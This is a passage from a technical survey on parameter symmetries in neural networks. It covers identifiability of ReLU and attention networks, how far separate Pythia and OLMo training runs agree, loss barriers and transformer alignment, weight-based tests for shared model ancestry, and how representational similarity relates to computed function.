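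Exact duplicates require exact equalities between weights, so random weights almost never contain them. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) conjecture that, for a broad class of activation functions, every function a network can compute has at least one weight setting that is identifiable once we set aside idle and duplicate units. Besides tanh, there are proofs for a large family of sigmoid-like functions and for activation functions that raise their input to a high power, but ReLU is much harder.

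### Hidden symmetries in ReLU networks

A hidden symmetry of a ReLU network is a change to its parameters that preserves the function but does not come from reordering units or positive rescaling. Zhao and colleagues take the simplest example from work by Grigsby and colleagues. A single unit computes ReLU(ax + b). With a = 0, it outputs zero for every x whether b = 0 or b = −1. Rescaling cannot turn (a, b) = (0, 0) into (0, −1), because multiplying (0, 0) by a positive number gives (0, 0).

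In deeper layers, such units don't need special weights. For example, suppose a unit in the second hidden layer computes ReLU(−2h₁ − 3h₂ − 1), where h₁ and h₂ are outputs of ReLU units in the first. Neither output can be negative, so the sum is never above −1 and the unit never fires. This remains true if the −2 changes to −2.1 or the −1 to −0.9. These settings fill a region with positive volume, so random weights can easily fall in it, whereas they practically never produce exact tanh duplicates.

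ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries even when every unit fires on some inputs. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, two units can pass a number through a layer unchanged. The nine-parameter network from the first section computes x₁ − x₂ if one of its outgoing weights is −1, and it can do this in infinitely many ways:

$$x_1 - x_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - c) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c - x_1 + x_2) + c$$

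On the input (5, 3), c = 0 gives 2 − 0 + 0, c = 1 gives 1 − 0 + 1, and c = 10 gives 0 − 8 + 10. All of these equal 2. Rescaling cannot connect these settings, because it cannot turn a bias of zero into anything else. Shahverdi and colleagues point to this identity as one of the obstacles to a general theorem, and GELU satisfies it as well. The two units in the example switch on and off at the same place, where x₁ − x₂ = c. According to Zhao and colleagues, Petzka and colleagues showed in 2020 that ReLU networks with one hidden layer have no hidden symmetries if one excludes such coincidences. (Idle units are an exception here too.)

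One way to measure redundancy is the functional dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the function changes when the weights change slightly. To calculate it, choose some inputs and write down how fast each output changes with each parameter. The result is a matrix, and its rank is the number of independent columns. The functional dimension at a weight setting is the highest rank that any finite set of inputs can give. For v·ReLU(ax + b) at a = 1, b = 0 and v = 1, the inputs 1, 2 and 3 give

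$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1\\ 2 & 1 & 2\\ 3 & 1 & 3\end{pmatrix}$$

where the columns belong to a, b and v. The first and third columns are equal, so the rank is 2, although there are three parameters. Rescaling explains the difference: a small increase in a has the same effect as a small increase in v. For a unit that never fires, all the entries are zero. Grigsby and colleagues found that the functional dimension can vary even within one fiber.

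Under some conditions, the known symmetries are the only ones. A ReLU network splits its input space into regions and applies a different linear formula in each. The borders are the places where some unit switches on or off. With two inputs, the border of a first-layer unit is a straight line. The border of a second-layer unit bends wherever it crosses a first-layer border, because the formula for its own input changes there. Rolnick and Kording showed in 2020 that these borders determine the weights up to reordering and rescaling, as long as each switch changes the network's linear formula. In the same year, Phuong and Lampert studied networks in which no layer is wider than the one before it. They proved that for every setting in some region of positive volume, the only other typical settings that compute the same function are its symmetric copies. Grigsby and colleagues later found such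 regions for networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. In their experiments, hidden symmetries were rarer in wider networks and more common in deeper ones.

In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) extended this to every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. The maximum functional dimension of such an architecture is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, which is 9 − 2 = 7 for the nine-parameter network. The "most" in the title refers to architectures and does not mean that most weight settings are identifiable. They also constructed a region of positive volume in which no smaller network of the same depth could compute the function, yet each fiber has hidden symmetries in the form of continuous families that rescaling does not explain.

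### What is proved for attention

For a single attention layer without rotary encoding, the known symmetries account for every way to get the same function when two conditions hold. Each head's query, key, value and output matrices must have the highest rank their shape allows, and no two heads may have the same product of query and key matrices. Almost all weight settings meet these conditions. If two such layers compute the same function, they have the same number of heads, and reordering the heads and changing their internal coordinates turns one layer into the other. Tran and colleagues restate this 2025 theorem and prove the counterpart for rotary encoding, which has a smaller symmetry group of rotations and scalings.

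The second condition excludes the attention version of duplicate units. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, note that two heads with the same score matrix have identical attention weights, so a single head can replace them if its value vectors are the sum of theirs. If their value vectors cancel, both heads can be removed. For grouped-query attention, Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, proved a local version of the theorem. Near a typical weight setting, all settings with the same function are related by two invertible matrices per group, one acting on queries and keys and the other on values and outputs.

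Stacked layers are harder because the network function specifies only the last layer's output. In early 2026, Shahverdi and colleagues still called identifiability an open problem for deep attention networks with softmax. The only proof they knew of covered single-head attention without softmax. In *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, Konda (2026) has since proved identifiability for almost all weight settings of softmax attention stacks with one head per layer. The proof covers stacks with no feedforward layers or residual stream, where every token can attend to every other.

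Konda's proof uses inputs whose tokens differ only by small amounts of order ε. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all of them, which brings them much closer together. The first layer moves the average token by an amount of order ε² and leaves differences of order ε³ between tokens. The second layer starts from those differences, so it moves the average by an amount of order (ε³)² = ε⁶, and the third moves it by an amount of order ε¹⁸. Because these effects differ so much in size, one can work out the first layer's scores from the largest effect, subtract everything that layer contributes, and continue with the next layer.

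Some weight settings are exceptions. If all of a layer's scores are zero, each output token is the plain average of the inputs, so all tokens become identical. The score matrices of later layers can then take any values without changing the network's function.

Even without such an exception, recovering the weights can be impossible in practice. If ε is 0.1, the third layer's effect is of order 10⁻¹⁸. Konda examined a three-layer stack with 96 weights in which 52 independent directions affect the function. When the query and key weights were small, a calculation in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic detected only 40 of them.

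A real language model also has many heads per layer, feedforward layers, normalization and a residual stream. Konda's theorem covers only a much simpler stack, and as of mid-2026 Tran and colleagues knew of no complete account of the symmetries across layers for any deep model. The roughly 26 million symmetry directions counted earlier for a model the size of Llama 2 7B are therefore a lower bound on the dimension of its fiber.

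### Equal loss is weaker than equal function

All these theorems assume that two networks agree on every input, but a test can only use finitely many. Whether finitely many are enough depends on the activation function. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a network with q parameters and an activation function such as tanh or SiLU, almost any choice of 2q + 1 inputs is enough. If two weight settings give exactly the same outputs on those inputs, they give the same outputs everywhere. For a model with 6.7 billion parameters, the test would need about 13.4 billion inputs and unlimited numerical precision. The theorem also allows any list of real numbers as an input, whereas a language model accepts only sequences of tokens.

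For ReLU networks, no finite set of inputs is enough. Three hidden units can produce a small bump:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.4) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.6)$$

This bump is zero everywhere except between 0.4 and 0.6, where it peaks at 0.1. However many inputs a tester tries, a narrow enough bump fits between two of them. Sarangi and colleagues use such bumps to construct different networks that agree on every tested input.

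Training compares networks by their loss, and networks with different outputs can have the same loss. If the correct answer is 4, for example, predictions of 3 and 5 have the same squared error. Some losses depend only on how similar a network's outputs for two inputs are to each other. Zhao and colleagues point out that rotating all the outputs together then changes the function but not the loss. Nguyen and Montúfar give a condition under which loss symmetries and function symmetries coincide: for any two different predictions, some possible target must give them different losses. Squared error meets this condition, since 3 and 5 have the same loss when the target is 4 but not when it is 5. But the result covers only loss symmetries that hold for all possible data, and a training run uses only one data set.

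Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures how much room there is to change a good weight setting without raising the loss much. As ε approaches zero, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and a smaller λ means more room.

Suppose there are two parameters, a and b, and the loss is a² + b². The settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is a² instead, b is free and the settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = ½. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only 10. When the loss rises quadratically in every direction from the best setting, λ is half the number of parameters, and redundancy makes it smaller.

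The coefficient also covers cases where counting free directions isn't enough. Suppose a network computes v·tanh(wx) and the correct output is always zero. Near the origin, the loss is roughly proportional to v²w². It is zero whenever v or w is zero, so the perfect settings form two crossing lines, and no single direction or dimension describes them at the crossing. Konda analyzes a similar crossing in an attention stack where each layer's query and key weights are two vectors of d numbers, all set to zero, and the value matrices are fixed. The coefficient is d/2 for any number of layers, because the later layers have no effect once the first has made all tokens identical. With d = 64 and four layers, the coefficient is 32, whereas an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with the same 512 weights would have a coefficient of 256.

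Because λ depends on the loss, the region it describes can include settings that compute many different functions, as long as the differences in their outputs add little or nothing to the loss.

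## Do separate training runs arrive at the same network?

Many weight settings have a low loss, and which one a training run reaches depends partly on the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples. With a new seed, the same recipe produces different weights, but the two networks might still behave alike. They might even be symmetric copies, whose weights differ only because one has its hidden units in another order or its residual stream rotated. We can compare outputs to see how alike the networks behave, but to find out whether they are copies, we have to undo the symmetries and then compare the weights.

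### How alike the runs behave

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is a public collection of such runs. It adds 45 training runs to the Pythia family of language models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The ten models of each size have the same architecture and were trained on the same text collection, the Pile. Models of the same size scored similarly on the four tests where every size did better than guessing. Only two of the 50 models scored far from the average for their size, and both had gone through sudden jumps in loss during training.

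Models with similar scores can still give different answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p-c}{1-c}$$

Here p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and c is the share expected by chance. With four options, all chosen equally often, c is 0.25. Two models that agree on 62.5 percent of the questions then have κ = 0.375/0.75 = 0.5. Van der Wal and colleagues found about this level of agreement when they compared each run with the original one, from roughly step 10,000 until training ended at step 143,000. Agreement was higher near step 1,000, at about 0.7, but they suspect that all the models were picking the same wrong default answers then. Models this small get many questions wrong even at the end of training, so some of the remaining disagreement probably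 comes from guessing.

A new seed changes both the starting weights and the order of the training text. EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1*, a web page from the group behind Pythia, also lists runs that are supposed to change only one of the two. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the runs labeled as having different starting weights all started from the same weights. The ordinary seeded runs, which change both, do start from different weights.

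Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the runs' full next-token probabilities instead of their answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions P and Q:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_s P(s)\log\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}$$

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q give every token the same probability. If P gives two tokens 0.5 each and Q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51 nats.

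At the start of training, all the runs give every token roughly the same probability, so their predictions hardly differ. Up to about step 256, the predictions become even more alike because all the runs learn how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, when the runs begin to use the context, their predictions diverge sharply. After that they slowly become more similar again, and this happens faster in larger models. The smallest models end up differing about as much as they did at the start. Every run keeps getting better at predicting text throughout training, even while the runs' predictions are diverging.

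Agreement between runs varies widely across tokens. By the end of training, the runs agree well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", but on rare tokens they are further apart than before training. The results for the largest model size may slightly understate agreement, because Fehlauer and colleagues used five of the ten seeds, and one of those five runs had loss jumps. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that the outputs of the two abnormal runs were much further from those of the other runs than the other runs' outputs were from one another.

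Researchers had seen similar disagreement in BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) summarizes this work. Zhong and colleagues (2021) and D'Amour and colleagues (2022) reported that models with nearly equal accuracy but different seeds disagree on individual predictions. McCoy and colleagues had reported in 2020 that such models also generalize differently to inputs unlike their training data. Changing the seed for the short final training on a specific task caused more disagreement than changing it for the long general training before it.

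Separate runs can differ more on unfamiliar inputs because training doesn't distinguish between functions that agree on the training data. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the training data, and one network learns to output x₁ while another learns to output x₂. Both output 5 on (5, 5), but on (5, 3) the first outputs 5 and the second outputs 3. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that this is common inside networks, because the inputs that reach a layer usually fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Two units can agree closely on that part and differ a lot elsewhere.

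Attention patterns fit this explanation. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) measures how much attention each token of a document receives, and compares each Pythia run with the average of the other nine runs of the same size. On ordinary text, agreement (1 is perfect) rises from 0.78 for the smallest models to about 0.94 for the largest. Among different models that split text into tokens the way Pythia does, agreement was 0.83 on real text, 0.72 when the words were shuffled and 0.60 on random tokens. These models differ in more than their seeds, and the shuffled and random texts were shorter, so the unfamiliarity of the text may not explain the whole drop.

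### Why "similar enough" does not sort networks into classes

If two networks count as the same whenever they differ by less than a set tolerance, sameness need not be transitive. Suppose we allow disagreement on at most 10 of 100 test questions. If models A and B disagree only on questions 1 to 8, and models B and C only on questions 9 to 16, then A counts as the same as B, and B as the same as C. But A and C disagree on all 16 questions, so they do not count as the same.

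A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Only a transitive relation can sort things into separate classes. In the example, B would have to share a class with both A and C, although A and C belong in different classes. Having exactly the same function is transitive, and so is being in the same orbit. Similarity within a tolerance is not, even if the tolerance is strict, because a long enough chain of small differences can connect two very different functions. KL divergence has another drawback, which is that it depends on the direction of comparison. Exchanging P and Q changes the 0.51 in the earlier example to 0.37.

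We can group networks by their distance from one chosen as a reference, but the groups then depend on that choice. *PolyPythias* measures agreement this way, by comparing each run with the original one. If two runs each match the original on 62.5 percent of four-option questions, they could match each other on anything from 25 to 100 percent.

Whether two training runs arrive at the same network or only similar ones matters for functionalism, because a system either realizes a given machine table or it doesn't. Close outputs are therefore not enough to show that two networks realize the same table.

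### What a loss barrier measures

To compare the weights themselves, researchers often blend two networks. They take a share λ of every parameter from network A and the remaining share from the corresponding parameter of network B. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves along a straight line from B to A. The loss barrier is the highest loss on this line minus the average loss of the two ends:

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1} L\big(\lambda\theta_A+(1-\lambda)\theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big)$$

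Two networks with the same function can have a high barrier between them. In the nine-parameter network that computes the distance between two numbers, the hidden units have incoming weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If we average this network with a copy whose hidden units are swapped, every incoming weight becomes zero, and the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. On (5, 3) the correct answer is 2, so the squared error rises from 0 at either network to 4 at their average. If we undo the swap before averaging, the two networks are identical and the barrier disappears.

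Separate training runs can learn the same features in different units. Bürgin and colleagues explain that the usual random starting weights treat all the units in a layer alike, so chance decides which unit learns which feature. Researchers have built networks whose units are not interchangeable, for example by fixing some of the weights at random values. When all runs share these fixed values, they sometimes assign the same features to the same units, and their weights can be averaged without first matching up the units. In other cases they don't, possibly because the fixed weights make too little difference on the inputs that the layer actually receives.

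Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, trace the idea of undoing the symmetries. In 2018, two groups found that curved paths of nearly constant loss connect separately trained networks. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that straight paths would usually work too, once the hidden units are in the right order. Nobody has proved this. In 2022, Ainsworth and colleagues published *Git Re-Basin*, which introduced methods for finding that order, and reached a loss barrier of zero for modified versions of a common image-recognition network.

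### Aligning two transformers

Aligning two networks means choosing, from all the symmetric copies of one, a copy whose weights are as close as possible to the other's. Every step below uses only the symmetries from the second section, so neither network's function changes.

1. Rotate the residual stream. Collect all the matrices that read from it or write to it in both networks, and find the rotation that brings the two collections closest together. A standard formula gives the exact answer.
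2. Match the attention heads. Compare the product of each head's query and key matrices, and of its value and output matrices, because these products are invariant under changes inside the head. Then pair the heads one to one so that the total difference is as small as possible.
3. Match the hidden units of each feedforward layer one to one, according to how similar their incoming and outgoing weights are.
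4. Blend the two networks with a randomly chosen λ and measure the blend's loss on some text. Adjust the rotation slightly in the direction that lowers this loss. Repeat this thousands of times.

Matching hidden units by hand is easy in a small case. Suppose network A has two units with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and network B has two with (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.2). For each pair of units, we multiply the weights entry by entry and add the products. Keeping the order gives 0.1 and 0.2, for a total of 0.3. Swapping B's units gives 0.9 for both pairs, for a total of 1.8, so we swap them because the total is higher.

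The first three steps are called weight matching and need no data. Adding the last one gives learned matching. Theus and colleagues trained two small language models from scratch, with six layers and vectors of 512 entries, and measured the barrier between them. It was 4.35 without alignment, 1.57 after weight matching and 0.41 after learned matching. When they let learned matching reorder the entries of the residual stream but not rotate it, the barrier was still 1.58, so reordering alone is not enough for these transformers, although it had been for simpler networks. Learned matching kept essentially the same order of heads and hidden units as weight matching and made only small corrections to the rotation.

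Li and Shen extended the method to much larger models. They also adjust the changes of coordinates inside attention heads, and they transform both networks instead of holding one fixed. Their barriers are for predictions on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Pair | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 9.89 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 |
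| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face 1.8B | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. The two Pythia-1B models each have a perplexity of about 17.7. The blend halfway between them has a perplexity of about 1,760 without alignment, which makes it useless, and 22.25 with alignment. The two OLMo-7B models have perplexities of 10.8 and 11.6, and their aligned halfway blend has a perplexity of 51.8.

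### How independent the pairs were

In each Pythia pair in the table, one model was trained on the Pile and the other on a deduplicated version, so these pairs don't compare seeds alone. The two 1.8B models were trained on different text collections. The OLMo pair probably comes from a hardware test that *OLMo* (2024) describes, in which the developers trained the model on two clusters with slightly different batch sizes. After two trillion tokens, the two runs had nearly identical evaluation results.

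The Pythia pairs may also have had the same starting weights. An undated blog post, *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, compares early releases of the standard and deduplicated 2.8B models using cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated random lists. The similarity was 0.99 after 1,000 training steps and 0.43 at the end of training. Two models with different random starting weights would hardly be so similar after 1,000 steps.

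Li and Shen did not test the 2.8B size, so this is only indirect evidence about their pairs. If those pairs did share a start, their hidden units began in the same order, and alignment had less reordering to correct than it would for separate seeds. That would explain why weight matching alone barely changed the barriers, from 6.28 to 6.04 for the 160M pair and from 4.60 to 4.75 for the 1B pair. But weight matching also did not help with their image-recognition transformers, so it may work badly on large models in general. The small models of Theus and colleagues are a cleaner test of networks trained separately from scratch, and the barrier between them fell to 0.41.

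### What a low barrier means

In learned matching, the rotations are fitted to lower the same quantity that the barrier measures. Li and Shen fitted them on about 400 million tokens of WikiText, then measured the barrier on WikiText's test articles, which were not used in the fitting but were the same kind of text.

The results show a sign of this fitting. Near either end of the line between the two Pythia-1B models, the aligned blends have a perplexity of about 13, well below the original models' 17.7. Symmetries leave the original models' functions unchanged, so they cannot improve those models. But they can improve a blend, and here they seem to have adapted the blends to Wikipedia. The barrier formula compares these adapted blends with the unadapted ends, which gives a rise in loss of 0.23. From the lowest point on the line to the middle, the loss rises by ln(22.25/12.99) ≈ 0.54.

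The aligned blends also do much worse on other tasks. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original Pythia-1B model answers 83.9 percent correctly, the aligned blend 64.4 percent and the unaligned blend 35.5 percent. On the easier part of the ARC science test, the figures are 56.7, 37.2 and 29.1 percent. Li and Shen acknowledge this gap and suggest fitting on more text might narrow it.

A low barrier shows that two networks have symmetric copies with low-loss blends between them, at least for the text that was tested. This is a substantial finding, given how badly the unaligned blends perform, but it does not show that the two networks compute the same function. Suppose the correct output is 2x, and one network computes x while the other computes 3x. At x = 1, both have a squared error of 1. The blend halfway between them computes 2x and has no error, so the barrier is zero even though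 the two networks disagree on every input except 0.

Li and Shen conclude that large models are "symmetry-related representations" that one can align and connect. If this meant that the models in each pair were symmetric copies of each other, they would have the same perplexity, apart from rounding. The two Pythia-410M models have perplexities of 22.3 and 24.5, so they cannot be in the same orbit.

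A high barrier doesn't prove that two networks are unrelated, because the search may have missed a better alignment. Li and Shen prove that transforming both networks allows no alignments beyond those available by transforming just one. Yet their barrier for Pythia-160M was 0.18 when they transformed both and 0.27 when they transformed one, a difference that comes entirely from how well gradient descent searched. The barrier of 1.53 for OLMo-7B is also only the best result so far, and a better search might lower it.

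If network A aligns well with B, and B with C, combining the two alignments may not give a low barrier between A and C, so low barriers do not sort networks into classes. Theus and colleagues report an argument by Ito and colleagues that alignments fitted to the loss are more prone to this failure than alignments based on the weights alone, because they may adapt too closely to one pair of networks.

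### Unit order as a sign of shared ancestry

The arbitrary order of hidden units makes it harder to blend models, but it is also useful. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test whether two models descend from the same starting weights.

Their method relies on the fact that training commutes with reordering. If we reorder the units of a starting network θ₀ and then train it, we get the same result as if we train it first and reorder the units afterwards:

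$$A(\pi(\theta_0)) = \pi(A(\theta_0))$$

Here π is any reordering and A is the whole training procedure, including the data and their order. Suppose unit 7 would have learned to respond to dates. If we move its starting weights to position 12, unit 12 learns to respond to dates instead. The equation holds for the usual training algorithms because they apply the same rule to every unit. It would fail if, for example, the learning rate depended on a unit's position.

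Since all orders of the units are equally likely before training, they are also equally likely after it. Unit 12 of one model is therefore no more likely to resemble unit 12 of a separately started model than any other unit in that model. Fine-tuning continues from a finished model's weights and usually leaves each unit recognizable in its old position. If the units of two models match position by position, the models almost certainly have a common ancestor.

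The simplest version of the test measures the distance between two models' weights, then shuffles one model's units at random and measures again. Zhu and colleagues did this 99 times for each pair. If the models started separately, each of the 100 orders, including the original, is equally likely to give the smallest distance. When the original order gives the smallest distance, the p-value is therefore 0.01, and a small p-value is evidence against separate starts.

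With 99 shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01. A faster version avoids this limit by pairing each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, as in alignment, and then checking whether the paired units have the same positions. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, where h is the number of units and d is the difference between the positions of two paired units:

$$r = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

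If four units all match their own positions, every d is zero and r = 1. If units 1, 2, 3 and 4 match units 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences are 4, 1, 1 and 4, so r = 1 − 60/60 = 0. With the 11,008 hidden units of a Llama-7B layer, a random order almost always gives an r within about 0.03 of zero, so even a weak tendency to keep positions is detectable. Each layer can be reordered separately, so the layers provide independent evidence, and Zhu and colleagues combine the p-values of all 32 layers.

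Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. In 69 of these pairs, the two models had a common ancestor, and the test gave an extremely small p-value for every one. One of the models, Llemma, was fine-tuned from CodeLlama, which was fine-tuned from Llama 2. The researchers count 750 billion tokens of training after Llama 2, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself, but the test could still detect Llemma's origin from the order of its units.

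Comparing outputs did not work nearly as well. CodeLlama was fine-tuned from Llama 2, yet their next-token probabilities differed more than those of the original Llama and Amber, which were trained separately.

Zhu and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same data, with different starting weights and a different data order. The weight-based test found no sign of common ancestry, with a p-value of 0.82 after 18 billion tokens and values of 0.64 to 0.79 at earlier checks. Eighteen billion tokens is a small fraction of a normal training run, but the mathematical argument doesn't depend on how long training lasts. Sharing a recipe and data does not put the two models' units in the same order. Under the same definition of independence, the standard and deduplicated Pythia-2.8B models would not count as independent if they shared their starting weights.

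Shared starting weights can also affect what one model learns from another. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model to favor a certain animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. They measured how often the second model came to favor the animal more strongly than any of the control models. When both models came from the same trained model, this happened in 97 percent of runs, and the animal's probability typically rose by 35 percentage points in those runs. When the models had the same starting weights but were trained with different data orders, it happened in 47 percent of runs, with a typical rise of 6 points. When the starting weights and data order both differed, it happened in 19 percent of runs, with a typical rise of 0.8 points.

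The effect was weaker when models did not share starting weights, but it persisted. In a family of OLMo models, sharing a text collection mattered more than sharing starting weights. The preference carried over in 48 percent of runs when the models shared only their text collection, and in 37 percent when they shared only their starting weights.

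## Can two networks compute the same function in different ways?

They can, as a small example proves. Each of these networks returns the larger of two numbers:

$$f_1(a,b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \qquad f_2(a,b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$$

On (5, 3), the first network adds 2 to 3 and the second adds 0 to 5. Their outputs agree on every input, but their intermediate values carry different information. Just before the final addition, the first network holds 4 and 0 for both (1, 4) and (2, 4), so it has already lost the value of a. The second holds 1 and 3 for (1, 4), and 2 and 2 for (2, 4). Renaming the internal states cannot turn one network into the other, because the first has one state for these two inputs and the second has two.

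Researchers usually know only that two trained networks are equally accurate on some task. If the networks differ internally, they may also compute different functions, even though no test has revealed the difference.

### Six types of network for one task

In the XOR task, a network receives two inputs, each 1 or −1, and has to tell whether their signs differ. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained 1,000 networks with two hidden ReLU units on the four possible inputs. The loss fell almost to zero in 296 of them, and these networks formed six types. Three types respond only to the difference between the inputs and three only to their sum. Here is one of each, rescaled to give whole numbers:

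$$g_1 = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1+2) + 1$$

$$g_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - 1$$

Both networks give 1 when the signs differ and −1 when they match. On (0, 0), which was not a training input, the first gives −1 and the second gives 1. They are therefore equally accurate on the task but compute different functions.

Theiss and colleagues compare the networks' internals with a representational similarity matrix. Each entry is the similarity of two inputs, found by multiplying each hidden unit's activation on one input by its activation on the other and adding up the products. In g₁, the hidden units output 2 and 4 on the input (−1, 1), and 0 and 2 on (1, 1), so the similarity of these inputs is 2·0 + 4·2 = 8. The four inputs form six pairs, with similarities 0, 8, 4, 0, 0 and 8 for g₁ and 0, 0, 0, 4, 8 and 8 for g₂. The correlation between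 the two lists is −0.03, so the matrices are almost unrelated.

The matrices can differ just as much when the networks compute exactly the same function. Suppose we give g₁ a third hidden unit, ReLU(3x₁ + 3x₂ + 6), whose outgoing weight is zero. The six similarities become 0, 8, 4, 36, 72 and 80. Their correlation is 0.08 with those of the original g₁ and 0.99 with those of g₂, which computes a different function.

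Theiss and colleagues built wider XOR networks in this way. Some computed exactly the same function but had nearly uncorrelated matrices, while others computed different functions but had highly correlated matrices.

### Adding, duplicating and scaling features

A feature, in this work, is the list of a hidden unit's activations across the inputs. Theiss and colleagues prove that all the symmetries they consider for networks with one hidden layer affect the features through three operations and their reversals:

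- Addition brings in new features, such as that of the idle unit above.
- Duplication repeats a feature, with the copies sharing the original's outgoing weight.
- Scaling multiplies a feature by a number, which the outgoing weight then divides out.

They count adding and removing units as symmetries, so their orbits contain networks of different widths. They do not claim that these orbits fill the whole fiber.

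With enough spare units, the operations can change a ReLU network's similarity matrix almost arbitrarily without changing the network's function. If the network takes at least 99 numbers as input, then for almost any 100 test inputs, 4,949 extra hidden units are enough to bring the similarity matrix's correlation with any chosen matrix as close to 1 or −1 as one likes. Neuroscientists often use such correlations to compare networks with brain recordings, so a high or low score alone is weak evidence about whether a network and a brain compute the same thing.

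One way to restore a link between function and features is to choose the network with the smallest weights. Theiss and colleagues minimize the sum of the squares of all the hidden units' weights and biases. An idle unit with incoming weights 3 and 3 and a bias of 6 adds 54 to this sum without affecting the function, so the minimum excludes it. For a contributing ReLU unit, the function depends on the length of its incoming weight vector (counting the bias) multiplied by its outgoing weight. If this product is 4, a length of 4 and an outgoing weight of 1 add 17 to the sum, while a length of 2 and an outgoing weight of 2 add only 8. The minimum therefore fixes the scale too, and each feature's weight in the similarity matrix then reflects how strongly it contributes to the function.

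Even among the smallest-weight networks for a function, some units may be exchangeable for their mirror images. Since ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2, a unit and its mirror image ReLU(−z) have the same bent part, |z|/2, and opposite straight parts, z/2 and −z/2. Exchanging them preserves the function only if the sum of the straight parts stays the same. If the straight parts are linearly independent, only one combination works, and all the smallest-weight networks share one similarity matrix, whatever their width. All six XOR types meet this condition. Weight decay pushes training toward small weights, but a real training run need not reach the minimum.

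### The skull and its copy

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more visible difference in networks that draw pictures. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its color. Running it on every pixel produces an image, and each hidden unit's activations form an image too, so one can see how the network builds up its output.

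Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. The site showed 15 images at a time, the visitor picked one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm changed their weights and connections to produce the next generation. One resulting network draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted it into an ordinary layered network that computes exactly the same function. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent.

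The two skulls look identical, but training only reduced the squared error on a grid of 256 by 256 pixels. The networks' outputs are very close at those 65,536 inputs, though they may differ slightly there or more strongly between pixels. The networks therefore have similar behavior, the loosest of the four grades of sameness.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes and mouth. Changing one particular weight makes the mouth open. In the trained copy, most units show irregular patches, the two halves match only in the final output, and changing a weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's organization "unified and factored" and the trained copy's "fractured and entangled". They found the same contrast in networks that draw a butterfly and an apple. In the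 evolved apple network, changing one of the weights only swings the stem.

They checked whether the trained network was just as orderly in a different basis, where combinations of units would show clean features that single units do not. They looked at the main directions of variation in each layer and also changed the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disorderly, and the evolved one still produced sensible variations of the skull. Networks with only ReLU units were disorderly as well, so the disorder does not require the original network's unusual mix of activation functions, which includes sines and Gaussians. In ReLU networks, the known symmetries can only reorder the units' pictures and change their contrast, so they cannot make a lopsided picture symmetrical.

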